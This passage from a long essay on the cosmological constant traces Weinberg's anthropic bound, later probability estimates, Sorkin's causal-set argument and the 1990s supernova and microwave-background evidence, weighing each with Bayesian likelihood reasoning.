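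The calculation resembles the one for a stone thrown upwards. Take a ball of matter with mass $M$ and radius $R$ that is denser than average by a small fraction δ. A speck of dust on its surface has an energy per unit of mass of

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\dot R^2 - \frac{GM}{R} - \frac{4\pi G}{3}\rho_\Lambda R^2$$

The middle term comes from the gravity of the ball's matter and the last term from the vacuum energy, which pushes outwards. Plotted against $R$, these two terms together form a hill, which the dust climbs as the ball expands. The summit is where the outward push equals the pull of gravity, which happens when the density of matter in the ball has dropped to $2\rho_\Lambda$. A ball with too little energy to reach the summit falls back and can become a galaxy, while one that passes the summit expands for ever.

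At the summit, where the radius is $R_*$, the two terms add up to $-\tfrac{3}{2}GM/R_*$. The ball's own energy is $-\tfrac{5}{3}\delta\,GM/R$ at an early time, when its radius is $R$. Of the factor 5/3, 1 comes from the ball's extra mass and 2/3 from its slower expansion, since the extra mass has already held it back a little. If ρ is the average density of matter at that early time, the ball falls back when

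$$\rho_\Lambda < \frac{500}{729}\,\rho\,\delta^3$$

Weinberg needed to know how dense the densest regions were to get a number. Old galaxies give a minimum, because a denser ball collapses sooner. With negligible vacuum energy, a ball finishes collapsing when the average density of matter in the universe has fallen to $500\rho\delta^3/243\pi^2$. Dividing the limit on vacuum energy by this density shows that the limit is $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3, times the average density of matter when the galaxies formed. Astronomers date galaxies by their *redshift*, $z$. Distances have grown by a factor of $1+z$ since a galaxy's light left it, so matter was then $(1+z)^3$ times as dense as now.

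| Redshift of the earliest galaxies | Matter density then (today = 1) | Limit on the vacuum energy (today's matter density = 1) | Limit divided by the measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 125 | 410 | 190 |
| 4.5 | 166 | 550 | 250 |
| 5 | 216 | 710 | 330 |

The last column uses the modern figure for the vacuum energy, about 2.2 times today's matter density. The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin, in *Anthropic predictions* (2004), notes that the most distant galaxies known when Weinberg wrote had redshifts of about 4.5, and rounds the limit to 500. Finding earlier galaxies would raise the limit, so Weinberg called his result "a lower bound on the anthropic upper bound". By 2004 astronomers had reported galaxies at redshifts up to about 10, which raises the limit to about 4,000.

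The 1987 limit was therefore about 250 times the value astronomers later measured. That is a difference of a little over two powers of ten, compared with at least 50 for estimates from particle physics.

However, the limit alone is no evidence for a multiverse. The physicist Lee Smolin, in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* (2004), compares it with a prediction by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. Hoyle reasoned that carbon is plentiful and that only stars could have made it, which they could do only if the carbon nucleus had a certain excited state. Experimenters then found the state. The deduction depends on the abundance of carbon, although people often describe it as a deduction from the existence of life. Similarly, anyone who can see galaxies can deduce that the constant is below Weinberg's limit, however many universes there are. Vilenkin agrees that such limits "are guaranteed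 to be right" and hardly count as predictions. Every explanation that allows for the galaxies we see gives the limit a likelihood of 1.

The multiverse matters for getting from the limit to an expected value. In a 1996 talk, Weinberg compared the situation to NASA sending an astronaut to a randomly chosen planet without life-support equipment. She arrives to find breathable air and a pleasant temperature. If she is the only astronaut, she should conclude that pleasant planets are fairly common. If NASA sent a million, she can conclude only that they are probably not much rarer than one in a million, because astronauts who landed on deadly planets would not have survived to consider the question. Similarly, a small constant in a single universe calls for a reason why constants tend to be small, whereas observers could find one without any such reason if there were a vast number of universes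 with different constants. But nothing would then make the constant smaller than observers require. Weinberg therefore expected a vacuum energy of 10 to 100 times today's matter density, writing in a passage that Vilenkin quotes that "there is no anthropic reason for it to be any smaller".

### What would have counted against the idea

In his 1987 paper, Weinberg named a result that would count against the explanation. If counts of galaxies rule out a constant within one or two powers of ten of the limit, he wrote, anthropic considerations "do not explain the smallness of the cosmological constant". A constant that large would help with two problems of the time, the shortage of visible matter and the apparent age of the universe.

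Galaxy counts can test this because the volume of space between two redshifts depends on how the universe has expanded. In 1986 the astronomer Edwin Loh used such a count to estimate the ratio of the vacuum energy density to the critical density, the total density that makes space flat on large scales. He got 0.1, with a range from −0.3 to 0.3. Weinberg recalled in *The Cosmological Constant Problems* (2000) that physicists recognised this value as too small for an anthropic explanation. Evidence cannot favour a theory whichever way it turns out, so anyone who trusted Loh's count should have lowered their credence in explanation (4). The later discovery of a larger constant restored that lost credence by showing that the count was misleading.

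Whether the value we now know meets the 1987 condition, taken literally, depends on which limit is used. With a limit of 550 times today's matter density, the threshold is a hundredth of that, or 5.5 times the matter density. In a flat universe, this makes vacuum energy about 0.85 of the total density. The measured share is about 0.69, so the explanation fails. With the cruder limit of 170, which leaves out the factor of 3.3, the threshold is a share of about 0.63, and the explanation passes. Weinberg's other expectation, of 10 to 100 times the matter density, was too high by a factor of at least four or five.

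### From the largest possible value to a typical one

A universe whose constant is just below the limit contains hardly any galaxies. If we are typical observers, we should expect to live where the constant is smaller and galaxies are common. Vilenkin made this argument explicit in a 1994 preprint, *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology*. He proposed a "Principle of Mediocrity", by which we should think of our civilisation as one picked at random from all the civilisations in all the universes. Physicists and philosophers still dispute this *typicality assumption*.

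He made only a rough estimate. If most galaxies form by a redshift of about 1, the density of vacuum energy should not exceed that of matter before then. Matter was eight times as dense at that redshift as it is today, so the limit on vacuum energy is about eight times today's matter density, or about 0.9 of the total. He judged that the actual value was probably comparable to this limit, which was less than four times the value astronomers found a few years later. The same paper predicted that galaxies had grown around *topological defects*, such as cosmic strings left over from the early universe. Measurements of the microwave background, the oldest light we can see, later ruled out defects as the main source of structure.

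In 1995, George Efstathiou published a more detailed calculation of how many galaxies as bright as the Milky Way would exist by now for each value of the constant. He found that the number dropped by a factor of about ten when the vacuum energy reached seven to nine times today's matter density. Weinberg found a mistake in the calculation. Efstathiou had assumed that a region must be up to 3.2 times as dense, on the usual scale for such calculations, before it counts as a galaxy, but the correct threshold always lies between 1.63 and 1.69. The error made galaxies form too late in the calculation, so their number was too sensitive to a small constant. By Weinberg's reading, correcting this roughly doubled the value at which galaxies became rare, which worsened the agreement with observations.

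Predicting a typical value instead of a limit helped, but it did not guarantee the right answer. Weinberg estimated in 1996 that even if most galaxies collapsed as recently as redshift 1, the average observer should find a vacuum energy more than ten times today's matter density, while observations allowed about three times. He noted that the median would be lower than the average, and concluded that most galaxies must have formed quite late for our universe to be close to the argument's prediction.

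### The calculation of 1997

The full calculation came from Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant* (1997). They start from a general formula for what a randomly chosen observer would measure:

$$P_{\text{obs}}(\rho_\Lambda) = \frac{A(\rho_\Lambda)\,P(\rho_\Lambda)}{\int_0^\infty A(\rho)\,P(\rho)\,d\rho}$$

Here $P$ is the prior, meaning how often each value occurs across the multiverse, and $A$ is the average number of astronomers in a universe with that value. The integral makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula covers only positive values. Negative values make a universe collapse, and the paper assumes that such universes contain few observers, without calculating how many.

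Nobody can count astronomers in other universes, so the paper replaces $A$ with $F$, the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies. This is reasonable if a given mass of galaxy produces the same number of astronomers whatever the constant is, and once a galaxy has formed, the constant has almost no effect on its stars and planets. The authors also hold all the other constants of nature fixed at the values we observe. If the prior is flat as well, it cancels, and

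$$P_{\text{obs}}(\rho_\Lambda) = \frac{F(\rho_\Lambda)}{\int_0^\infty F(\rho)\,d\rho}$$

The flat prior is the most important assumption. The constant could in principle range over the energies of particle physics, and Vilenkin estimated that the values that permit galaxies fill only a fraction between $10^{-120}$ and $10^{-60}$ of that range. Any smooth prior is nearly flat over so narrow an interval. Its height cancels out of the calculation, so the result does not depend on whether the full range extends to the Planck density or stops far below it.

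The prior could still change sharply near zero if zero were a special value. If it followed a power of $\rho_\Lambda$, for example, it would either vanish or become infinite there. Martel and colleagues reply that the cosmological constant is a problem because zero has no special significance in known physics. The total is zero only if large, unrelated terms happen to cancel. They compare the prior to the distribution of temperatures in Antarctic ice, which must end at absolute zero and at the melting point, but which nobody would expect to do anything unusual at zero degrees Fahrenheit.

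The reply depends on those large terms being real, as did the earlier argument against a logarithmic prior. If the prior were logarithmic, with each power of ten equally common down to $10^{-200}$ in Planck units, at most about 3 per cent of observers would find a constant as large as ours, and for nearly all observers it would be far too small to detect. The reply also assumes that no mechanism favours zero, so the probabilities it supports are likelihoods under explanation (4) and are not evidence against explanation (1).

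Two years later Garriga and Vilenkin, in *On likely values of the cosmological constant*, objected that a real model might not give a flat prior even over a short range. They considered a field whose energy acts as the constant and varies from place to place. To imitate a constant, the energy must change extremely slowly as the field changes. A tiny range of energies then corresponds to an enormous range of the field, over which the slope of the energy can vary considerably. For example, if the energy has regular ripples, some values of the constant are more common than their neighbours. In some of their other models small values are more common, which improves the agreement with observation. Weinberg replied in 2000 that a large class of models does give a flat prior. The flat prior is therefore a reasonable default, but nobody has derived it from an established theory.

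### How likely a value like ours was

To find $F$, Martel and colleagues used a simple model in which a thinner shell surrounds each dense ball, and the two together have the average density. Some of the shell collapses after the ball does. The starting densities follow a bell curve, whose width sets the scale of the result. About half of observers measure a constant less than half the average value. The middle 90 per cent measure between 0.02 and 3.7 times the average, and only 0.36 per cent measure less than a thousandth of it. A value extremely close to zero is improbable because so few universes have one, even though galaxies form very readily there.

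The authors could not simply predict a value. They had to get the width of the bell curve from the microwave background, which NASA's COBE satellite had measured, and converting that measurement into early densities requires knowing the constant in our own universe. So for each value that our constant might have, they calculated what fraction of observers would see one that small.

The other complication was that nobody knew how large a lump of matter has to be to produce observers. It must have enough gravity to hold on to the heavy elements that exploding stars scatter, since planets need them. The paper considers several sizes by smoothing out variations in density below a certain length, measured in megaparsecs (about 3.3 million light years each). A length of 1 megaparsec corresponds to the bright inner part of a large galaxy, and 3 to a small group of galaxies. Smaller lumps form earlier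 and can do so even when the constant is larger, so counting them raises its expected value.

The range of 5 to 12 per cent for the probability of a constant as small as ours appears in Weinberg's talk of 2000, for a vacuum energy share of 0.7 or less. People usually quote one of those two figures and credit it to the 1997 paper, which contains neither. The review *Cosmology and particle physics* (2000) does so, and in *Living in the Multiverse* (2005) Weinberg recalled the 12 per cent as a result of the 1997 work. The 1997 paper gives the range of values that observations then allowed and a table of probabilities. Adding up the table's entries gives the third column below. The last column comes from putting a share of 0.7 and an expansion rate of 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec into the paper's formulas.

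| Smoothing length (megaparsecs) | Values allowed in 1997 (average over observers = 1) | Probability of a value that small or smaller | The same for a share of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 3 to 9% | about 5% |
| 2 | 0.015 to 0.1 | 4 to 18% | about 12% |
| 3 | 0.03 to 0.15 | 7 to 24% | about 20% |

The familiar figures follow from the paper's method, and they differ mostly because opinions differ about how big a galaxy has to be. Later recalculations with better data changed the figures somewhat. For all three lengths, our constant is lower than most observers would find, but not absurdly low.

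These percentages show how far out the measured value lies in the distribution. Bayes' rule needs the probability of the measured value itself, within its error bars, so the percentages cannot be used as likelihoods.

Martel and colleagues again named a result that would count against anthropic arguments, writing that these would not explain the constant if it turned out to be more than a hundred times smaller than the average. According to their table, 2.8 per cent of observers would find a constant that small. Weinberg recalled that the editor of the *Astrophysical Journal* objected to publishing anthropic calculations, and that they had to present the article as a strong argument for abandoning the anthropic explanation if the constant proved too small.

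### Prediction or repair

The history is more complicated than Barnes's account, in which Weinberg predicted the constant before anyone measured it and his limit was close enough to take the calculation seriously. By 1997 Martel and colleagues themselves held that observations had excluded values near the original limit. They had replaced the limit with a typical value, which was smaller and so fitted the observations better. They also knew of hints that the constant was positive. In 1995 Jeremiah Ostriker and Paul Steinhardt had argued that it made up about 65% of the critical density, and Martel and colleagues used the pair's constraints to decide which values were still allowed.

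Dates don't matter in Bayes' rule, because a likelihood is the same no matter who calculates it or when. Yet many scientists give a theory more credit for predicting a fact than for *accommodating* it, or fitting a fact the theorist already knew. Smolin, for example, says that a multiverse argument has force if nobody has yet looked for the predicted property.

In *The Epistemic Advantage of Prediction over Accommodation* (2003), the philosopher Roger White defends this preference. He argues that a successful prediction is evidence that the theorist has a reliable way of arriving at theories, but a successful accommodation is not, because a theorist who sets out to fit the data will fit them whether or not her methods are any good. For example, a forecaster shows some skill by correctly predicting Saturday's weather on Friday, but not by explaining it on Sunday, because she would have found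 an explanation for any weather.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argue in *Prediction versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) that the danger of fitting a theory to known data is overfitting. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a graph, including the errors, and will then do badly on new points. A theorist who already has the data is tempted to add bends. But if she guards against this, for instance by penalising complicated curves, accommodation need not be inferior to prediction. On this view, the date of a calculation is a clue to overfitting, which we no longer need once we can check for overfitting directly.

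The anthropic theorists deserve moderate credit on White's argument. They took a risk, because in 1997 the constant could easily have turned out too small to fit their prediction. Preliminary supernova data from 1996 pointed to a share below 0.5, which Martel and colleagues mentioned but did not use because they considered it too uncertain. But the theorists' record up to then was mixed. Weinberg's expectation of 10 to 100 times the matter density was too high, and Vilenkin's paper was wrong about topological defects. Vilenkin's error came from another part of his argument, about how the universe inflated, but it still counts in judging how reliable this way of theorising was.

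Hitchcock and Sober's approach is more useful here, because the calculation has few adjustable parts and we can work out how much each adjustment raised the probability. If every value up to the 1987 limit of 550 were equally likely, the probability of a value of 2.2 or less would be 0.4 per cent. The 1997 calculation gives 5 to 20 per cent. The whole revision therefore raised the probability by a factor of about 12 to 50, of which the choice of smoothing length accounts for a factor of 4.

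Even a reader who regards every change as special pleading should therefore reduce the evidence by a factor of about 50 at most. That is a lot in an ordinary comparison of theories, but little next to the factor of $10^{57}$ by which the fine-tuning problem counts against chance if the large vacuum terms are real. Most of the revision was not special pleading. Anyone could have seen in 1987 that a typical value must be lower than the largest possible one, and the loss of galaxies near the limit follows from gravity. The choice of 3 megaparsecs is harder to defend. The authors justify it by supposing that observers might somehow need a whole group of galaxies, and it happens to give the best fit.

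### Sorkin's fluctuating constant

Rafael Sorkin, a physicist who works on quantum gravity, reached the right order of magnitude for the constant with a different argument. *Aspects of Everpresent Λ (I)* (2023) dates his argument to 1987, the year of Weinberg's limit. The argument comes from *causal set theory*, in which spacetime consists of separate elements, much as matter consists of atoms, and these elements are related only by which can influence which.

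The number of elements in a region measures its volume in space and time, but only approximately. If elements are scattered at random, like raindrops on a pavement, a region that should contain $N$ of them will typically have about $\sqrt N$ more or fewer. Sorkin combined this with an idea from a variant of general relativity, that Λ and the volume $V$ of spacetime are linked by an uncertainty relation like the one between position and momentum. As *Out of Nowhere* (2020) summarises the result, in Planck units,

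$$\Delta V \sim \sqrt V, \qquad \Delta\Lambda \sim \frac{1}{\Delta V} \sim \frac{1}{\sqrt V}$$

The relevant volume is the volume of our past, which is roughly the fourth power of the age of the universe. The uncertainty in Λ is then about 1 divided by the age squared. The universe is about $8 \times 10^{60}$ Planck times old, so the uncertainty is about $10^{-122}$. The measured Λ, in the same units, is about $3 \times 10^{-122}$.

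Sorkin's estimate was closer than Weinberg's and just as early, and it needs no other universes and no assumption about typical observers. Causal set theory would deserve at least as much credence as the multiverse if early, correct predictions were all that mattered, but credence also depends on how plausible a theory was beforehand, and many physicists who accept the arithmetic doubt the premises. *Out of Nowhere* calls Sorkin's argument suggestive but says it needs more rigorous and more precise models.

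The argument gives the size of the fluctuations but assumes they are centred on zero. This is an especially large assumption, because explaining why the large contributions to the vacuum energy should average to zero is most of the original problem. *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About How Causal Set Theory Can Help* (2023) acknowledges that the step from the size of the uncertainty to the value of Λ is the one ingredient that causal set theory does not supply. Since the fluctuations can be positive or negative, the argument also did not predict a positive constant.

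The proposal also made a testable prediction that the vacuum energy stays roughly comparable to the density of matter at all times, because the typical size of Λ shrinks as the universe ages and the volume of its past grows. Physicists therefore call the proposal *everpresent Λ*. In *Is the cosmological "constant" a nonlocal quantum residue* (2007), Sorkin wrote that his constant is "just as constant as Hubble's constant", which changes as the universe expands.

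This variability is the proposal's weak point. Regions on opposite sides of the sky have largely separate pasts, so Λ should fluctuate differently in each and make the microwave background uneven. John Barrow showed in *A Strong Constraint on Ever-Present Lambda* (2006) that the background is uniform enough to rule out all but small fluctuations. Later studies also limited their size, though those limits depend on further assumptions. *Aspects of Everpresent Λ (I)* treats the later limits as a guide to what future models should change.

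## 1990 to 2000: indirect evidence, the supernova results and who was persuaded

In January 1997 Martel and colleagues described the evidence for a positive cosmological constant as "still equivocal", despite "persistent hints". Within a few years, most cosmologists had accepted that the constant, or something much like it, existed. Testing whether the constant differs from zero doesn't require a theory of the vacuum or an explanation of the constant's value. The case for a nonzero constant depends on how probable the observations would have been if it were zero, and that depends mostly on how large astronomers' errors could have been.

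### Stars that seemed older than the universe

The *Hubble constant* measures the present rate of expansion as the speed at which a galaxy one megaparsec away recedes from us. If galaxies had always receded at their present speeds, a Hubble constant of 77 kilometres per second per megaparsec would mean that the expansion began 12.7 billion years ago. In a universe containing only matter, gravity slows the expansion, so it was faster in the past and the universe must be younger than that. A positive cosmological constant speeds the expansion up, which makes the universe older for the same present rate. The table gives ages in billions of years and densities as fractions of the critical density, the total density at which space is flat.

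| Contents of the universe | Age at a rate of 77 | Age at a rate of 65 | Age at a rate of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter 1, no constant | 8.5 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Matter 0.2, no constant | 10.7 | 12.7 | 16.6 |
| Matter 0.3, constant 0.7 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 18.9 |
| Matter 0.2, constant 0.8 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 21.0 |

The oldest known stars are in globular clusters, which are dense balls of up to a million stars. Heavy stars are bright and burn out first, so the brightness of the heaviest survivors gives a cluster's age. In 1995 Bolte and Hogan put the oldest clusters at 15.8 ± 2.1 billion years. *Evidence of Dark Energy Prior to its Discovery* (Marcy 2024) averages the main measurements of the expansion rate up to 1995 and gets 77 ± 6 km/s/Mpc. At that rate, a universe without a cosmological constant would be younger than its oldest stars. In 1993 Kevin Krisciunas had calculated that an age of 15 billion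 years and a rate of 80, with no constant, would require a negative amount of matter.

Marcy concludes that by 1996 the probability of a zero cosmological constant was below 2.5 per cent. But that figure is the probability, given the measured ages, that the oldest clusters are younger than 11.6 billion years. It is not the posterior probability of a zero constant, because the calculation includes no prior and no likelihood for the rival hypothesis.

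Bayes' rule gives a milder result. In a case that Marcy considers favourable to a zero constant, the expansion rate is 69 km/s/Mpc and matter is at a quarter of the critical density. The universe is then 11.7 billion years old without a constant, and 14.4 billion with one large enough to make space flat. If the clusters formed 0.4 billion years after the Big Bang, an age estimate of 15.8 ± 2.1 billion years for them is about seven times as probable with the constant as without it. A physicist who had given a non-zero constant a probability of 5 per cent should have raised it to a little over 25 per cent.

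Even that was too much, because the estimated ages contained an error that the error bars didn't cover. The ages depended on the distances to the clusters, and around 1997 measurements by the Hipparcos satellite suggested that the clusters were farther away than astronomers had thought. Their stars were therefore brighter, and brighter stars burn out sooner. The best estimate for the oldest clusters fell to 11.5 ± 1.3 billion years, and with that figure the same comparison no longer favours a constant. Marcy points out that later work raised the ages again, to about 12.3 ± 0.6 billion years, which restores some of the conflict. This vindicates the early papers' conclusion, though nobody could have relied on that later work in 1996.

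### Too little matter

Clusters of galaxies provided a different kind of evidence. A large cluster should contain ordinary and dark matter in the same proportion as the universe as a whole. Most of its ordinary matter is hot gas, whose mass astronomers can estimate from its X-rays, and the cluster's gravity gives the total mass. Astronomers can infer the density of ordinary matter in the whole universe from the amounts of light elements that nuclear reactions produced in the first few minutes, since those amounts depended on that density.

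In 1995 Ostriker and Steinhardt combined these measurements in *Cosmic Concordance*. At an expansion rate of 65 km/s per megaparsec, their figures make ordinary matter about 3.6 per cent of the critical density and about 13 per cent of the matter in clusters. Dividing the first figure by the second puts all matter at a little over a quarter of the critical density. If matter had supplied the whole critical density, ordinary matter should have made up less than 4 per cent of a cluster's mass.

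The pattern of galaxies on the sky led to a similar conclusion. In the early universe, radiation outweighed matter and kept small clumps of dark matter from growing. This phase lasts longer in a universe with less matter, so large structures end up stronger relative to small ones. In 1990 Efstathiou, Sutherland and Maddox argued that the observed large-scale structure was too strong for a universe with a critical density of matter. They proposed that a cosmological constant supplied as much as 80 per cent of the critical density.

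Both arguments show that there is too little matter to make space flat, but neither shows that a constant exists. The universe could be flat, with a constant making up the difference, or *open*, with curved space and no constant. Bahcall and Fan simulated the growth of structure in both kinds of universe and found no significant difference. The case for flat space was theoretical. According to the theory of *inflation*, the universe expanded enormously in its first instant, which would have stretched any curvature until it was almost undetectable.

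Suppose that in 1990 a physicist assigned a probability of 75 per cent to a flat universe of matter alone, 20 per cent to an open universe without a cosmological constant, and 5 per cent to a flat universe with one. If measurements of matter rule out the first, the other two keep their odds of 4 to 1, so the probability of a constant rises from 5 to 20 per cent. More precise measurements of matter would not raise it further.

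### A constant of about 0.65

Ostriker and Steinhardt assumed that space is flat and mapped which combinations of expansion rate and matter density agreed with every reliable observation. Besides the evidence from clusters and clustering, they required the universe to be at least 11.5 billion years old. They also used *gravitational lensing*, in which a galaxy's gravity bends the light of a more distant object and produces several images of it. A large cosmological constant increases the volume of space out to a given redshift, and therefore the number of galaxies that could act as lenses. Astronomers had found too few lenses for the constant to exceed 0.75 of the critical density.

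The constraints agreed only in a small region, with the constant at 0.65 ± 0.1. Removing any one constraint hardly enlarged that region, so several measurements would have had to change together to allow a constant of zero. Lawrence Krauss and Michael Turner reached almost the same range in the same year, 0.6 to 0.7, and wrote that the data required a constant unless at least two of the fundamental observations were wrong.

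These estimates include the value of about 0.7 that astronomers later measured, and Marcy is right that this was not a lucky guess. But the narrow error bar applies only if the universe is flat. Ostriker and Steinhardt set open universes aside because inflation can produce them only with delicate tuning and because fewer of them fit the observations. In the published version of their paper, they still conceded that the observations did not rule out an open universe.

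### Why the belief in zero survived

Each piece of evidence depended on an *auxiliary assumption*, a further claim that a hypothesis needs in order to predict anything. The argument from ages assumed a high expansion rate, but Allan Sandage's group kept finding rates between 45 and 62. As the table shows, at a rate of 50 even a universe containing only matter would be 13 billion years old. In 1992 Carroll, Press and Turner reviewed the ages and asked, "is there really any problem at the moment?" The argument from X-ray gas assumed that clusters are a fair sample of the universe, and the argument from clustering assumed that all dark matter was made of slow particles. Ostriker and Steinhardt themselves acknowledged that a mixture of types of dark matter might fit the observations.

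If there is a 30 per cent chance that an assumption is wrong in a way that makes a universe without a cosmological constant look as if it had one, an observation that relies on that assumption can favour the constant by a likelihood ratio of at most about 3 to 1. The three arguments of the early 1990s were not independent, so their ratios could not simply be multiplied. All three used the expansion rate, and two could not distinguish a constant from an open universe. Three independent ratios of 3 would have multiplied to 27, enough to raise a credence of 5 per cent to 59 per cent.

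In August 1996 the first supernova measurement gave evidence against a large cosmological constant. Perlmutter, Gabi and colleagues, in *Measurements of the Cosmological Parameters Omega and Lambda*, used seven distant supernovae to measure how the expansion had changed. For a flat universe, they found a constant of 0.06 of the critical density, with an upper limit of 0.51 at 95 per cent confidence. They described the result as inconsistent with the models that used a large constant to solve the age problem. If the universe is flat and the errors follow a bell curve, the result favours zero over 0.65 by about 9 to 1, which is enough to cancel the 7 to 1 from the ages of stars.

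So it was still reasonable to expect a constant of zero, though perhaps less confidently than many theorists did. Polchinski, who badly wanted an exact zero, recalls spending ten years hoping that the problems of the ages and the missing matter would go away.

### The supernovae of 1998 and 1999

A type Ia supernova is the explosion of a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star like the Sun. These explosions can differ in peak brightness by a factor of three, but in 1993 Mark Phillips showed that the brighter ones fade more slowly. Astronomers can therefore correct for most of the variation by measuring how fast a supernova fades, and estimate its distance to within about 7 per cent.

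A supernova's redshift shows how much the universe has expanded since the explosion, and its distance shows roughly how long that took. If the expansion was slower in the past than it is now, space took longer to stretch by a given factor. The light therefore travelled farther, so the supernova looks fainter than one with the same redshift in a decelerating universe.

In 1998 Riess, Filippenko and colleagues published *Observational Evidence from Supernovae for an Accelerating Universe and a Cosmological Constant*, which compared 16 distant supernovae, 10 of them new, with 34 nearby ones. The distant supernovae were 10 to 15 per cent farther away than expected in a universe with matter at 0.2 of the critical density and no cosmological constant. They were also about a fifth fainter than expected, or 0.25 to 0.28 *magnitudes*, where one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5 in brightness.

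The team corrected for the fading in two ways. The constant was positive by 3.0 standard errors with one method and 4.0 with the other. Assuming flat space raised these figures to 7 and 9. When the team instead set the constant to zero, the best fit required a matter density of −0.38 ± 0.22 times the critical density, which is impossible.

A rival team, Perlmutter, Aldering and colleagues, published *Measurements of Omega and Lambda from 42 High-Redshift Supernovae* in 1999. They compared their 42 with 18 nearby supernovae and gave a 99 per cent probability that the constant is positive, with an allowance for the systematic errors they had identified. In a flat universe they found matter at 0.28 of the critical density, which leaves 0.72 for the constant. Without assuming flat space, they could measure only a combination of the two shares:

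$$0.8\,\Omega_M - 0.6\,\Omega_\Lambda \approx -0.2 \pm 0.1$$

Here $\Omega_M$ is the density of matter and $\Omega_\Lambda$ is the density of the cosmological constant, both as fractions of the critical density. Even if there were no matter, $\Omega_\Lambda$ would be about a third, and a higher $\Omega_M$ requires a higher $\Omega_\Lambda$.

Both teams calculated these confidence levels from priors that spread credence evenly over a continuous range of values, with nothing extra at exactly zero. The 3.0 standard errors of Riess's team therefore correspond to a 99.7 per cent probability that the constant is above zero rather than below it, not that it differs from zero. Most physicists before 1998, however, had put a large share of their credence on exactly zero.

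Comparing a non-zero constant with an exact zero requires a marginal likelihood. With matter fixed at 0.2, the more cautious method of Riess's team gives a constant of 0.65 ± 0.22. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally credible for a non-zero constant, this result favours it over an exact zero by about 40 to 1, whereas reading 99.7 per cent as a probability would give more than 300 to 1. The team's other method gives 0.88 ± 0.19, which raises the ratio from 40 to about 16,000 to 1. Yet the two methods used largely the same data, and their distances for the faraway supernovae differed on average by only 0.03 magnitudes. The ratio is too sensitive to take literally, since a small change in method multiplies it by 400.

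### Dust and changing supernovae

The obvious alternative explanation was dust, which also makes distant objects look faint. Ordinary dust absorbs more blue light than red, so it would have made the distant supernovae redder than nearby ones, and they were not. Larger grains could produce "grey" dust, which dims all colours equally. But if such dust lay inside galaxies, some supernovae would shine through much more of it than others. Riess and colleagues calculated that enough grey dust to explain the faintness without a cosmological constant would scatter the brightnesses by about 0.40 magnitudes. They observed a scatter of 0.21, and measurement errors explained most of that. Even if grey dust caused all of the observed scatter, the average dimming would be only 0.05 magnitudes, a fifth of what was needed.

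Grey dust spread evenly between galaxies would pass this test. The team had only plausibility arguments against such dust. One was that the thin gas between galaxies contains few of the heavy elements that make up dust grains.

Another worry was that supernovae had changed over time. The distant ones exploded four to six billion years earlier than the nearby ones, when stars were on average younger and contained fewer heavy elements. Nearby galaxies offer a partial test, because some contain mostly old stars and others many young ones. Distances measured from supernovae in the two kinds of galaxy differed by only 0.04 ± 0.07 magnitudes, whereas a difference of 0.25 was needed to explain the faintness of the distant supernovae without a cosmological constant. The spectra of near and distant explosions also looked alike. Riess and colleagues still called evolution "a serious concern", because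 they did not know exactly what kind of star explodes.

They also considered the possibility that we live in a region with less matter than average. The nearest supernovae suggested that the space around us was expanding about 6 per cent faster than space farther out, as it would in such a region. Leaving out the seven nearest reduced the evidence from 3.0 to 2.4 standard errors with one method and from 4.0 to 3.1 with the other.

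Persis Drell, Thomas Loredo and Ira Wasserman used a Bayesian calculation to address the worry about evolution in 2000. They found signs that the near and distant supernovae differed, and added a simple term that let the brightness of supernovae drift with redshift. The drift and the cosmological constant affected the data so similarly that it was hard to tell them apart. When they did not favour a flat, open or closed universe beforehand, the likelihood ratio was about 1, so the supernova data left the probability of a non-zero constant essentially unchanged. When they assumed flat space, the case for a constant was stronger, but it still depended on how much drift they allowed.

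As with any adjustable number, the result depends on how plausible each value was beforehand. A drift of a quarter of a magnitude that imitates a constant is possible, but the comparison of old and young galaxies makes it look unlikely, so a ratio of 1 seems too pessimistic. More distant supernovae could help tell the two apart, because the constant mattered less when the universe was denser, whereas a drift might well keep growing with distance. In 1998 Riess's team had only one candidate at a redshift above 0.9, and they left it out of their main results because they had no spectrum to confirm its type.

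### How an unknown error limits the evidence

Suppose the constant is zero. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that some unrecognised error makes the distant supernovae look too faint anyway, and let $s$ be the chance that random scatter does so when there is no such error. The likelihood ratio in favour of a non-zero constant is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,s} \;<\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

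Observing more supernovae reduces $s$, the chance of a statistical fluke, but does not change $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 10 per cent, the ratio stays below 10 whether $s$ is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Riess and colleagues wrote that confidence in their results depended on understanding systematic errors rather than on a larger sample.

Suppose a physicist gives a non-zero constant a prior of 5 per cent and sees a 10 per cent chance that an error mimics the signal. These numbers are invented, but neither is absurd for 1998. Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 have a non-zero constant and show the signal, while 95 of the other 950 show it by mistake. Her credence rises to 50/145, or about 34 per cent, which is a large change, but she still thinks the constant is probably zero.

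The agreement between two competing teams made the result more credible, because they ran separate searches and analyses and a mistake by one was unlikely to affect the other. But they studied the same kind of explosion and took many of their nearby supernovae from the same survey in Chile, so some errors could affect both. Suppose that, besides the 10 per cent chance of an error common to both, each team had a 10 per cent chance of a separate mistake that would mimic the signal. One team's result would then favour the constant by about 5 to 1, and both together by about 9 to 1. Adding a hundred more teams that used the same method could not raise the ratio above 10 to 1.

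### The microwave background in 2000

A larger ratio required evidence that didn't depend on dust or changes in supernovae. Ostriker and Steinhardt had already named the best candidate in 1995: the slightly warmer and cooler patches that sound waves in the hot gas of the early universe left in the microwave background. Physicists can calculate the true size of the strongest patches, and their apparent size depends on the curvature of the space their light has crossed. They should look a little under one degree across in flat space and smaller in an open universe. Finding patches of the flat-space size would therefore rule out every open model, and failing to find them would rule out every flat one.

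In 2000 a team whose telescope had flown over Antarctica on a balloon reported that space is close to flat. Nothing in this measurement depends on supernovae. The patches measure roughly the sum of the matter and the constant, while the supernovae measure something close to the difference between them, and estimates of the mass in clusters give the matter alone. Any two of these are enough to calculate the constant:

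| Evidence used | Constant as a share of the critical density |
|---|---|
| Supernovae, with matter at 0.3 | 0.73 |
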